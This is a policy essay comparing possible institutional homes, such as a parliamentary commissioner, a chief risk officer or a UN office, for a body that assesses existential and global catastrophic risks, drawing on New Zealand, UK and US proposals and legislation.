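# Where to house an office for existential risks, and whether the US government should run it

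## What the office would do, and how to judge a home for it

An existential risk office is a permanent, staffed body that studies threats that could end humanity or cripple it for good, compares them, and presses people in power to act on them. Governments already employ specialists on epidemics, asteroids and nuclear weapons, but this office would look at all such dangers together. Its home is the institution that appoints its head, pays its staff and can close it down, and proposals differ on which institution that should be. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) argues for a commissioner answerable to New Zealand's parliament. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, proposes a United Nations Office of Existential Risk Reduction.

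The case for such an office starts with the fact that each country tends to spend too little on preventing worldwide disasters, because it bears the whole cost of its efforts and gets only a share of the benefit. Government departments also give these risks too little attention. Boyd and Wilson noted that they are busy with daily business, that each thinks its own risks important, and that hardly any of them watches for dangers the government itself creates. Their main example is Covid-19. New Zealand's officials had planned for pandemic influenza, although experts had been warning about coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak. They had not considered closing the border, which the country ended up relying on.

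Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people with policy roles in artificial intelligence or biotechnology, drawn from the British government, the US Congress, the UN, the European Commission, companies and civil society. They found similar doubts about present arrangements to be widespread, and several interviewees expected improvement only after a disaster. A UN official working on health security told them in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Sixteen people, some of whom the researchers reached through personal contacts, cannot represent all policymakers. But the same doubts came up across different institutions and both technologies, which Nathan and Hyams took as support for treating the risks as one challenge.

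### What counts as an existential risk

The best-known definitions of existential risk cover more than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential risk in his 2020 book *The Precipice* as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis, a research group that has compared the definitions, stresses that extinction is only one way for this to happen. Civilisation could also collapse with no prospect of recovery, or a single fundamentalist creed could permanently dominate the world. Boyd and Wilson use the term in the same broad sense.

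Congress chose a narrower definition. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Some scholars also use the term this way; a recent review, *Extinction of the human species*, uses existential risk and extinction risk interchangeably.

Both sides also use a broader term, global catastrophic risk. The US law defines it as the risk of events that would seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Boyd and Wilson set the threshold at the death of a tenth or more of the human population, trillions of dollars of damage, or both. Every existential risk is a global catastrophic risk, but humanity could recover from many global catastrophes.

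Whether a nuclear war counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on the definition. The Global Priorities Project cites a model of an all-out exchange of 4,000 weapons, in which the planet cools by about 8°C and nobody can grow food for four or five years. Some people might survive in parts of Australia and New Zealand. If their descendants lived on indefinitely but could never rebuild an advanced society, the war would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition and by Boyd and Wilson's, but not by Congress's.

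The definitions also differ on permanent tyranny. The Global Priorities Project lists global totalitarianism among the leading existential risks. A world dictatorship need not lead to extinction, so an office limited to extinction would have no reason to study it. The law's broader term could cover it, but Congress did not name it among its examples. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, the study that followed from the law, also omits it and covers six other hazards: artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

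Each definition has drawbacks, but extinction is at least a matter of fact. "Potential" depends on a judgement about which futures are worth having, and Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Convergence Analysis reports that Ord would even count an irrevocable end to technological progress as an existential catastrophe, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state. Many people would disagree, and an office using the wide definition would have to take a side. It would also have to investigate whether the government it works for could become a lasting tyranny, which would be awkward.

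The office should cover all global catastrophic risks and treat the existential ones as the worst cases. Even an office meant only to prevent extinction would need that breadth. The Global Priorities Project points out that no event in the last few thousand years has killed more than a fifth of humanity, so it is very hard to know how civilisation would respond to one that did. One disaster can also set off another, or leave society weaker when the next arrives. The Project takes no position on whether recovery is likely, and the office could start work without taking one either.

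### Five functions

Proposals for the office tend to mix different jobs. Boyd and Wilson list more than thirty, from finding flaws in existing plans to sending New Zealand experts abroad. Most fall under five functions: assess, warn, coordinate, audit, and direct money or rules. Each function in that list gives the office more power than the one before and requires more from its home.

Assessing risks means estimating how likely each catastrophe is, what it would do, and how much a given effort would reduce the risk, then ranking the results. This takes specialists from many fields, money and time, but hardly any authority, so a private body can do it. The Global Challenges Foundation, for example, published a 56-page report in December 2025, according to the World Academy of Art and Science's list of global risk reports. But outsiders usually lack secret information. When Boyd and Wilson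 wrote, New Zealand was keeping its national risk register (the government's list of the risks it plans for) out of public view, so nobody outside the government could check the estimates.

Unlike an estimate, a warning has to reach particular people in time. The office needs access to a minister, a legislature or the UN Secretary-General, and its head must be able to deliver unwelcome news without losing the post. Boyd and Wilson describe Covid-19 as a "black elephant", a catastrophe that experts widely predicted but governments ignored. More research alone would not have made governments heed those predictions.

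Coordination means getting separate ministries or countries to plan together, run exercises and settle who does what. The office needs standing to do this, because a ministry with its own budget and minister can refuse an invitation from a university more easily than one from the prime minister's staff. Boyd and Wilson hold that only governments and international agencies can balance interests across sectors in this way.

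An auditing office checks whether the bodies responsible for a risk have done what they promised, and tests their plans against events worse than any in the historical record. It needs a legal right to see documents, and protection from the bodies it examines. Peter Gluckman, formerly New Zealand's chief science adviser, and Anne Bardsley wanted the country's Auditor-General to oversee risk assessment for a similar reason, since that office reports to parliament rather than the government.

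The greatest power the office could have is to decide which programmes get funds, or to bind laboratories, companies or states to safety requirements. A legislature would have to grant this power by law, or states by treaty, and the people who must obey will ask what right the office has to command them.

An office can start with assessment and take on more later, but some homes limit how far it can expand. A university centre can assess risks, and can warn ministers if they are willing to listen, but it will never write binding rules for a weapons laboratory.

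A national government could place the office beside its head of government, in its parliament or inside a department. The United States is a special case because an American office might try to serve the whole world, not only Americans. The United Nations could host the office on behalf of nearly all states. The office could also sit outside government, either in a university, like the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, or in an independent organisation funded by donations.

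### Accountability: to whom, for what, with what sanction

Wherever it is housed, an office with influence over matters of survival should be accountable to somebody. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as the right of some people to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. By this definition, publishing a full annual report does not make an office accountable if nobody can act on what the report shows.

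Accountability in this sense always comes after the fact, as when impeachment punishes past conduct. Grant and Keohane class a presidential veto as a check instead, because it stops a bill before it becomes law. The timing is a particular problem for existential risk, since the worst kind of failure would leave nobody to hold the inquiry. Whoever judges the office will have to do so while it operates, by looking at which dangers it has examined, what reasons it has published, and whether it has corrected its mistakes.

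Grant and Keohane describe two models of who is entitled to judge an institution. Under participation, the people affected by its decisions judge it, and under delegation, the people who gave it power do. Voters in a democracy belong to both groups, so few people notice the difference. Internationally the two groups are different, and one office cannot easily satisfy both. Governments created and fund the World Bank, and the major financial powers control its board, so under delegation the Bank answers to the US Treasury secretary, among others. Under participation it would answer to the poor people who live with the results of its loans.

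Delegation also has two versions. An agent does what its principal wants. A trustee, such as a judge, uses its own judgement within the duties of the post and may have to defy the people who appointed it. An existential risk office has to be a trustee, because its warnings would be worthless if it told its government only what the government wished to hear. A trustee can still be removed for neglecting its duties, but not for bringing bad news.

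Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability that already operate in world politics. Applied to an existential risk office, they would look roughly like this:

| Mechanism | Who judges | What could happen to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | A minister or the UN Secretary-General removes its head |
| Supervisory | States or other bodies that oversee it | A board of governments narrows its mandate |
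| Fiscal | Whoever funds it | A parliament or a donor cuts the budget |
| Legal | Courts | A judge rules that it exceeded its powers |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Very little, as it sells nothing |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | Other research bodies stop relying on its estimates |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | People stop believing its warnings |

Judged by these mechanisms, multilateral organisations are probably the most accountable institutions in world politics, according to Grant and Keohane, because states supervise them closely and control their money. The difficulty is that they answer to powerful states, not that they answer to nobody, as critics often claim.

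A powerful democracy like the US answers to its citizens, courts and legislature, but foreigners can hold it to account only through the opinion of other governments and damage to its reputation. Before the Iraq war of 2003, France, Germany and Russia tried to deny the invasion legitimacy, but the US invaded anyway. The main exception is the World Trade Organization, where even strong states have accepted formal rulings on their conduct.

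Independent organisations answer to their donors and members, and to anyone whose good opinion they need. In 1995 Greenpeace alleged that Shell's Brent Spar rig held 5,000 tons of oil, and ran a campaign that did the company serious harm. It then had to admit that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's own figure. The correction came late and from outside Greenpeace. An independent risk office that raised a false alarm could do similar harm and leave those it hurt with as little formal redress.

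Most of this rests on argument and example. Grant and Keohane cite only one systematic comparison, which the One World Trust published in 2003. It covered five multilateral organisations, six companies and seven non-governmental organisations, and found no significant difference between the three types in overall score. Each type had members near the top and near the bottom. The kind of home may therefore matter less for accountability than the terms its founders write.

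Giving everyone affected a vote is not feasible. A worldwide vote would need a worldwide public with a shared sense of who belongs to it and what it decides, and Grant and Keohane see no such public. In surveys from the 1990s, only 15 per cent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world. Being affected is also too loose a test for who gets a say. It would entitle anyone who buys petrol to take part in meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Existential risks are the extreme case, because they affect everyone alive and everyone who might live later. Future people may have the most to lose, as Boyd and Wilson observe, but they have no voice in decisions taken now.

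### Legitimacy: who decides, how, and with what results

An office can be accountable and still lack the right to do its job. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. An office could have one kind of legitimacy without the other. It would need normative legitimacy to deserve cooperation and sociological legitimacy to get it.

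Buchanan and Keohane use "ruling" to mean issuing rules and attaching penalties to breaking them or benefits to keeping them. An office that only assesses risks does not rule anyone, so it needs much less legitimacy. It needs more as it begins to coordinate and audit, and it must meet the full standard once it directs money or issues rules.

Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple standards of legitimacy. The first is the consent of states, which is inadequate because many states abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The second is the consent of democratic states. Buchanan and Keohane keep this as a strong presumption, but they don't think it is enough. Weak countries often have little choice but to join, so their consent is barely voluntary. Officials make many decisions that voters never considered. And democratic governments exist to serve their own people, so they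 tend to disregard foreigners' interests. The third standard, global democracy, would answer that last objection, but the conditions for it do not exist.

In place of these, Buchanan and Keohane propose what they call the Complex Standard. Democratic states should go on consenting to the institution. The institution should not persist in serious injustice, it should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and it should follow its own procedures and goals. They cite the UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq as a failure to meet the last of these conditions, because more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. The institution also has to give outsiders the information they need to check whether it meets these conditions, and to dispute the terms on which it is accountable. If it refuses, outsiders may suspect that something is wrong,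 as a car buyer would if the seller did not let a mechanic look under the bonnet. Buchanan and Keohane treat injustice, benefit and integrity as matters of degree. The more of these conditions an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

Claims to legitimacy also differ in their source. Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist, distinguishes input legitimacy from output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens taking part or from decision-makers responding to what citizens want, and output legitimacy comes from results. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019), who study the European Union, add the quality of the process in between, meaning how accountable the decision-makers are and how transparent, inclusive and open their work is.

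Scholars often assume that input and output can make up for each other, so that people accept having little say if a policy works, and accept a poor result if they approved the policy themselves. According to Schmidt and Wood, good process can't make up for poor input or output, but bad process can discredit both. They say process matters most where political input is remote and where results are hard to determine in the short term.

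If no catastrophe happens, nobody can prove that an existential risk office prevented one. Small successes, such as a better plan for an outbreak, may help, but they provide little evidence of how well the office handles the largest dangers. For most of its life, the office will have to rely on who chose it and how it works to gain acceptance. This weakens any argument that a capable government or group of experts may simply take on the job and earn acceptance by doing it well.

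### From seven features to six tests

Boyd and Wilson offer the most explicit list of what the office should be like. They worked backwards from seven ways in which governments mishandle extreme risks, and named a feature to answer each:

- anticipatory: it searches for dangers that have no precedent, including those whose cause nobody has yet identified
- central: it gathers information about all the risks and sets priorities across them
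- coordinating: it gets departments and sectors to work together
- apolitical: election cycles and party interests do not steer its work
- transparent: outsiders can review its evidence and criticise it
- adaptive: it changes its methods as knowledge and technology change
- accountable: somebody in particular is responsible for oversight of the risks.

The list suits a country advising itself. A commissioner in Wellington would answer to members of parliament elected by the New Zealanders who live with the consequences of the advice. A similar office in Washington that covered the whole world could have all seven features, including strict accountability to Congress, while people in Nigeria or Indonesia had no part in choosing its head, setting its priorities or judging its work.

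Boyd and Wilson write that those most likely to suffer harm must have representation and that the office should be able to take a global and intergenerational view, but neither point is among the seven features. A global view would not be enough anyway, because an official can think hard about foreigners without giving them any say.

Their article includes two conditions that the list omits: ample resources, and protection from later governments, including a legal guarantee of funding. The list also mixes working habits with things that only a home can supply. A good director can make an office anticipatory or adaptive almost anywhere, but cannot give it access to the cabinet, a secure budget or a board with foreign members.

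A home for the office should be judged mainly on what it supplies: access, independence, representation, answerability, resources and durability. Access covers whatever the office needs to be central and to coordinate, including secret information, without which some assessments are guesswork. Independence is stricter than being "apolitical", because the office needs protection from party politics and also from whoever creates the risk, which may be the government that houses it. The representation criterion comes from the participation model and from Buchanan and Keohane's point about foreigners. Answerability combines transparency, accountability and the power to impose sanctions.

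| Test | Question | Functions that lean on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can the office put a finding directly before people able to act on it, and read the secret information on which the finding depends? | Warn, coordinate, audit |
| Resources | Can the home pay for specialists on all the major risks at the same time? | Assess |
| Independence | Can the office publish a finding against a body that creates a risk, without that body being able to block it, cut the budget or dismiss the head? | Warn, audit |
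| Representation | Do people whom the risks threaten, including those outside the home's own country, have a formal say in the office's leadership or agenda? | Coordinate between countries, direct |
| Answerability | Can identified people outside the office demand explanations from it and penalise it for poor work? | Audit, direct |
| Durability | Would the office survive a hostile new government, the loss of its main funder or twenty years without a disaster? | All five |

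A home that meets only one part of a two-part question gets a no. Under representation, the most a home can do for future people is appoint someone to speak for them, since they cannot literally have a say.

A home can be worth using even if the answer to some of the six questions is no, and how much each answer matters depends on what the office does. An office that lacks independence cannot credibly audit its own host. Lack of representation is a serious fault in an office whose rules would bind foreigners, and a smaller one in an office that only publishes estimates. It still matters there because someone has to decide which risks to study first.

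### Where the tests conflict

Suppose the office's staff conclude that a defence ministry's research programme could release a dangerous pathogen. If the office belongs to the prime minister's department, its staff may have read the classified files, and its head can raise the matter with the prime minister the same day, but the prime minister can order them to keep quiet. If it belongs to a university, its staff have probably never seen the files, but the ministry will find it much harder to stop them from publishing.

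Every choice of home involves a trade-off between access to decision-makers and independence from them. Boyd and Wilson describe how New Zealand's Public Health Advisory Committee, an in-house body, became powerless under a government that did not support it. They also note that agencies at arm's length can speak independently, but a new government can ignore their advice or abolish them. The parliamentary commissioner is meant to fall between the two, close to decision-makers but outside their chain of command.

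Secrecy also makes an office harder to hold to account, because staff who work with classified material cannot publish all their reasons for outsiders to judge. Boyd and Wilson accept that a government may need to withhold highly sensitive parts of a risk register, provided that the presumption favours openness. Buchanan and Keohane reach a similar view about international institutions. They concede that openness can do harm, because negotiators who bargain in public tend to take aggressive positions, which makes talks more likely to break down.

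It is hard to make an office both independent and answerable, because an office that nobody can punish answers to nobody. The trustee model helps by having others set the office's duties in advance and letting them remove its head for neglecting those duties, but not for reaching an unwelcome finding. In practice this distinction is hard to maintain, because a government that dislikes a finding can usually fault how the office reached it. Funding creates the same problem, since a funder that can stop payment to punish waste can also do so to punish candour. States have withheld their UN dues to press their demands.

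Wider representation tends to reduce access. Grant and Keohane remark that the most inclusive international organisations are often the most divided, precisely because they include everyone. A government that shares intelligence with a close ally will also hesitate to give it to an office whose board includes its rivals.

Making an office durable also protects it if it works badly. Boyd and Wilson warn that institutions are better at defending their procedures than at examining them, but acknowledge that projects lasting decades need some rigidity. If the founders make the office hard to abolish, they will also have to give someone the power to reform it.

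## Placing the office inside a national government

A national government can give an existential risk office legal powers, tax money and secret intelligence, but how much of each the office gets depends on where it sits in that government. Researchers have written detailed plans for New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the British government has had since 2021 to act on them.

### Eight possible seats in New Zealand

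Boyd and Wilson considered eight places for the office in Wellington and checked each against their seven features.

| Seat | Main advantage | Main defect |
|---|---|---|
| Risk team in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Already exists, works across ministries and can take an issue to the prime minister | Politicians could use it for their own ends, and its risk register is secret |
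| Parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks | Independent, with wide powers and a clear duty to advise | Outside the core of government, which can ignore the advice |
| Parliamentary select committee | Likely to last, and can hold inquiries | Members have their own agendas, and parliament has made too little use of experts |
| Commission, like the Climate Change Commission | Independent advice under a legal mandate | The government can ignore it, and it could struggle to cover such different risks |
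| Team under the chief science adviser | Specialists in decisions under deep uncertainty could serve every ministry | The work can change with the adviser or the government |
| Ministry for the Future | Could gather more experts in one place than the other options | Its advice may bend to what the minister expects, and ministries work poorly across boundaries |
| Auditor-General | Already exists, is apolitical and reports to parliament | Risk would be one job among many in an office built around auditing |
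| Advisers in every agency | Draws on each agency's own expertise and makes long-term thinking routine | Nobody compares the risks, and familiar problems drown out new ones |

Some of these defects have already shown up. Peter Gluckman's office published a series of reports on understanding risk, but the series stopped once his term as chief science adviser ended and the government changed. In Britain, the foresight team in the Government Office for Science works on projects that a department will champion, so it is unlikely to study a danger that no department wants to take on.

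Experience abroad also supports the worry that familiar problems will crowd out new ones, since telling a body to think about the future does not seem to be enough to get extinction onto its agenda. Finland's parliament has a 17-member Committee for the Future, and the Finnish government reports once in each election cycle on the next 10 to 20 years. The 2018 report was about the future of work. Sweden's Council on the Future, which brought together seven members of parliament and the prime minister, had working groups on jobs, a fossil-free society and global coordination. Boyd and Wilson also looked at Singapore, which has a think tank and a horizon-scanning centre inside its government, and concluded that none of the foreign schemes could do what they wanted from the office.

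Boyd and Wilson preferred the commissioner, a post they modelled on New Zealand's parliamentary commissioner for the environment. Parliament could design the post from scratch, without inherited habits, and limit it to extreme risks. The commissioner would not face election, and parliament could pick someone who understands the subject. A select committee would work alongside the commissioner and provide oversight.

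The commissioner would also have immediate work. Since 2022, New Zealand law has required the head of every government department to publish a briefing on medium- and long-term risks every three years, independently of ministers. Boyd and Wilson expect departments to need help with this, because the country lacks the think tanks, universities and large companies that develop long-term views elsewhere. The commissioner could help with the parts of the briefings on risk.

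The comparison somewhat favours the commissioner, because Boyd and Wilson judge the prime minister's department by how it works now but the commissioner by how the post might work under a well-drafted law. They accept that other structures could succeed if designed around the same seven features. Governments also sometimes seem to ignore the environment commissioner, the closest real example of such a post.

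### Three lines of defence in the United Kingdom

The British plan, Ord's (2021) *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, divides the work between several bodies. It adapts a model used by banks and other companies, in which the people who run each part of a business manage its risks, a separate risk team oversees them, and independent auditors check the whole system.

In Ord's version, government departments are the first line. Eight new units of two to six civil servants would each manage particular risks day to day.

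| Unit | Where it would sit | Staff | Yearly cost | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Business department | 3 | £260,000 | Track progress in AI and bring technical experts into government |
| Biological security | Health department | 6 | £514,000 | Press for checks on orders of synthetic DNA |
| Extreme climate change | Business or environment department | 3 | £259,000 | Make sure policy covers the roughly 5% chance of more than 6°C of warming |
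| Defence and cybersecurity | Ministry of Defence | 3 | £272,000 | Keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons |
| Electrical grid | Business department or Cabinet Office | 2 | £182,000 | Plan for solar storms and attacks on the grid |
| Research | UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder | 3 | £248,000 | Commission work on AI safety, biosecurity and forecasting |
| Risk management | Cabinet Office or Treasury | 2 | £182,000 | Reform the national risk assessment and the rules for valuing future benefits |
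| International | Foreign Office | 2 | £172,000 | Call for a treaty on risks to humanity's future |

The second line is a chief risk officer with an office of 11 people, including the officer. The officer would assign each risk to a minister, hold the minister to account for dealing with it, and make sure departments' plans were adequate. The office would also rate how vulnerable the country is to each risk, because it is hard to judge from likelihood alone whether existing defences would hold. The third line is a National Extreme Risks Institute, a legally independent body with a staff of 13. It would audit the government's work and advise the chief risk officer.

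Ord put the total cost at £8.26 million a year. Running the three lines would take £4.12 million of that, roughly half for the departmental units and a quarter each for the office and the institute. The other £4.14 million would pay for the first projects: £2.19 million for AI, £1.63 million for defence and cybersecurity, and £318,000 for biosecurity. Several of the larger proposals have no price, including computing power for AI safety researchers, work to strengthen the grid, and a national service to identify unknown pathogens from patients' samples. The £8.26 million would therefore pay for 48 staff and the first projects, but protecting the country would cost much more.

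The units also don't closely match Ord's view of the dangers. Ord's rough estimates for the next century give a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI and one in a thousand from climate change, but the two units have the same number of staff. Much more of the project money goes to AI than to climate change. Nuclear war has no unit of its own.

It is less clear where the chief risk officer would sit. Ord would ideally build the office out of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that compiled the national risk assessment. That arrangement favours access, but Ord would also ideally make the office a non-departmental public body, which favours independence because such bodies work at arm's length from ministers.

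Ord proposed that the officer report to both the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, and an oversight committee chaired by the head of the independent institute. In some companies, the chief risk officer similarly reports to both the chief executive and a committee of the board. The committee Ord proposed would help if the government wanted to suppress a finding. However, the institute's head would be supervising the official whose work the institute audits, and might share the blame for failures the institute ought to expose.

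An earlier version of the plan, which Ord submitted to a parliamentary inquiry as *Three lines of defence*, gave the chief risk officer's job to a deputy national security adviser. That arrangement would have firmly favoured access. Ord also mentioned that philanthropists might provide around £5 million, more than a year's running costs. A government that accepted such an offer would have to make sure the donors did not choose which risks the office studied.

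### What the House of Lords proposed and what Britain built

The House of Lords, the upper house of the UK parliament, appointed its Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee in October 2020. The committee heard 85 witnesses, and its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), described a system with three main faults.

The committee's first complaint was that officials compiled the National Security Risk Assessment largely in secret. The Natural Hazards Partnership, a group of public bodies that checks parts of the assessment, could not review all of it because some of those bodies lacked security clearance. The committee read a restricted version and concluded that much of the information should be public.

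Ministers were also barely involved. Officials in each department wrote the assessments, and the secretariat's director, Roger Hargreaves, was only "pretty sure" that cabinet ministers approved them all. The government suspended the ministerial subcommittee on threats and hazards in July 2019, months before the pandemic.

Nobody formally audited the departments' preparations either. Each risk had a lead department, but the secretariat could not force other departments to help. Hargreaves described its approach as "carrot rather than stick". Charlotte Pickles, who directed the think tank Reform, told the committee that the Department for Education had no specific policy for a pandemic.

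The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside the ministries and led by a government chief risk officer. It would set standards for preparedness, audit departments against them and publish independent analysis. Ministers would sign yearly reports on the audits and put them before parliament. A permanent council of experts would challenge the office's work, and a digital library would preserve the lessons of past emergencies and exercises.

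This office would be both overseer and auditor. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, by Ord and the heads of two research centres, calls a clear distinction between those roles fundamental. An office that audits departments against its own standards can catch a department that falls short, but may not notice that a standard is wrong. Before Covid-19, a department could have met every standard for pandemic influenza and still had no plan for a lockdown. The council of experts would reduce this danger but not remove it.

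The government replied in March 2022 with the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It agreed with the aim of stronger accountability but postponed a decision on the new office and the chief risk officer until two other inquiries had finished. It had already set up a ministerial subcommittee, and it accepted a yearly parliamentary debate on the risk assessment and promised to try out a system of standards for checking preparedness. It agreed in principle to share as much of the assessment as possible, but spoke of giving information to people who need it, which is weaker than the presumption of publication that the committee wanted. The changes it accepted outright did little to change departments' authority.

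In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the committee, reminded peers how badly the old system had failed. Officials had said that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people in Britain, but some 211,000 had died by the time of the debate. The minister speaking for the government pointed to a new resilience directorate and a COBRA unit, named after the government's crisis committee. Both were in the Cabinet Office and worked with the departments responsible for each sector, but neither was the independent body the committee had asked for.

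The government also issued a Resilience Framework, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, called promising but short of the change Britain needed. More recently, the Cabinet Office set out its progress and next steps in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The public can also follow a dashboard through its page *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), which officials updated in late November 2026. These publications make the government's work easier to check, although the government produces them itself.

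In November 2026, almost five years after the first committee's report, another committee of peers examined the subject. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) made similar criticisms. According to *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report* (Raj, 2026), the committee found the government "complacent" and most resilience plans out of date. The plans still dealt with emergencies one at a time, with little allowance for several happening at once or for one causing another.

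The new committee wanted a cabinet minister solely responsible for resilience, and a chief resilience officer with the rank of permanent secretary, the top official in a department. It also wanted the prime minister to make a yearly statement to parliament. These changes would give resilience more weight inside the government, whereas the 2021 committee had wanted its chief risk officer to sit outside the ministries.

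### Access to the leader or independence from the government

Britain's experience shows that an office near the prime minister can lack the prime minister's attention. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat was in the Cabinet Office when the government suspended the ministers' subcommittee. Something similar has happened in Scotland since the pandemic. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that each government in the UK have a single cabinet-level committee on civil emergencies that meets regularly, chaired by the leader or deputy leader. Scottish ministers had planned for a separate group on pandemics to meet every six months. But the Scottish Government's progress update, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), records that the group received a written briefing early that year instead of meeting, and that its next meeting had no date.

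Secrecy is a problem for an office near the leader, though governments partly choose how much to keep secret. In 2021 New Zealand still kept its risk register secret, while Britain had published a version of its register. Boyd and Wilson pointed out large gaps in the British version, which mentioned nuclear attack but not nuclear winter, and artificial intelligence only once in passing.

The evidence on political use is more mixed. Hargreaves told the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that the British process was "pleasingly free of any sense of political interference". Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, agreed that officials should assess the risks separately, but wanted ministers to take responsibility for the final priorities. A more serious criticism came from Lord O'Donnell, a former Cabinet Secretary, who said the government did not properly evaluate the dangers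 of its own major political decisions. Staff who work for the prime minister are badly placed to do this, because they would have to list the prime minister's policy as a threat to the country.

Housing the office in parliament avoids that conflict, and it need not cut the office off from government. The 2021 committee obtained the restricted assessment and held two private conversations with ministers about improving it. The government answered the committee's recommendations in under four months, but ministers could still postpone the most important one. A permanent commissioner could have asked about it again every year. Parliament's record isn't strong either. Pickles told the committee that parliament's last report on pandemic risk was more than a decade old.

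Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, doubted that any minister or ministry could solve the problem. He thought such a minister would never be senior enough to make the prime minister and the Chancellor of the Exchequer spend money on something that was not happening. He preferred an independent body, established in law, that would use publicity and yearly reports to put pressure on the government. The 2026 committee's proposal for a cabinet minister rests on the opposite assumption, that the subject needs more influence in cabinet.

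Letwin's own evidence contains a partial counterexample, the Ministry of Defence, which he told the committee spends a lot of time and money planning for events that have not happened. A ministry can therefore take remote dangers seriously, at least if preparing for them is its main purpose and it has a large budget. A new resilience minister would have that purpose but probably not a large budget. An independent body would not control spending either, and its publicity might fade after a few years without a disaster.

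Coordination should stay close to the leader, while parliament should host the auditing and public warnings. A unit near the leader can bring departments together and read classified files. An independent parliamentary commissioner can report that the ministers' committee has stopped meeting, or that a government policy is itself a danger. New Zealand and Britain both had a risk team near the prime minister when these proposals appeared, but neither had the independent body. A small country that can afford only one new body should start with the commissioner.

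Neither seat gives foreigners a formal say, although many of the risks cross borders. The paper by Ord and the heads of the two centres suggests that chief risk officers from around the world meet yearly to compare their assessments. The meetings would help the officers learn from one another, but people in countries without such an officer would still be left out.

### Turf disputes with departments

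Critics often object that a separate risk office would fight with the departments already in charge. The Cabinet Office similarly warned in its 2022 reply that a new body might unintentionally weaken the accountability of those who manage the risks. If a central office were responsible for pandemics, the health minister could neglect them and blame the office when one arrived. Health officials might also resent the office and tell its staff as little as possible.

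Ord's plan deals with the problem of blame by leaving each risk with its department. The CSER paper compares the chief risk officer to a conductor, whom nobody expects to play the solos. The Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) noted that people disagreed about the job. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee wanted someone to find and resolve problems that cut across government, while the Lords wanted someone to analyse and audit preparedness. Under both proposals, however, the chief risk officer would manage no risks, and the senior officials who already answer for them would continue to do so.

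Even without a new office, departments already fail to work together. Sir Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser, asked the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee who "holds the stick" to make them cooperate, and could see no obvious answer. A Ministry of Defence exercise on Covid-19 and Brexit suggested that departments were planning separately, without understanding how much they relied on each other's support. A chief risk officer who can assign risks would provoke some arguments, but it is better to have them before a disaster.

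Ord's plan would still leave some friction. Three people in the business department would work on AI risk, a fourth in the chief risk officer's office and a fifth at the institute. If they weren't careful, all five could ask the same officials for the same information. It would also be unusual for an appointed official to tell elected ministers what they are responsible for. A minister who objected would go to the prime minister, so the officer could do little with the power to assign risks without the prime minister's support. A parliamentary commissioner would cause fewer disputes, because they would not take over anyone's work, but they could not settle existing ones.

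The rule that departments are responsible for risks works least well for dangers that fit no department. A newly discovered threat may be nobody's responsibility for months while ministries argue over it. The chief risk officer should be responsible for it during that time, with a deadline for handing it to a named minister.

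## What the United States has built so far

The United States has a law on existential risks but no office for them. In 2022 two senators proposed that the president set up a committee to assess all these risks together. The law Congress passed that December does not create one, but requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs disaster relief, to coordinate an assessment every ten years. Other American bodies have dealt with single dangers, such as pandemics or artificial intelligence, and several have since closed or come under new control.

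### How the committee dropped out of the bill

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* on 23 June 2022. The bill gave the president 90 days to form an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk. Its members would represent the national security adviser, the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Defense, the chair of the Federal Reserve and the heads of about a dozen other bodies. FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience and a senior representative of the president would co-chair the committee.

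The president, with the committee's support, would have a year to send Congress an assessment of the risks. A second report, due six months later, would assess whether the government's plans to keep itself running would work after a global catastrophe, and propose a budget for improving them. The president would also have a year to produce a strategy for supplying Americans with food, water and shelter. Mark Green, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the same design for the House's version of the yearly defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* (2022).

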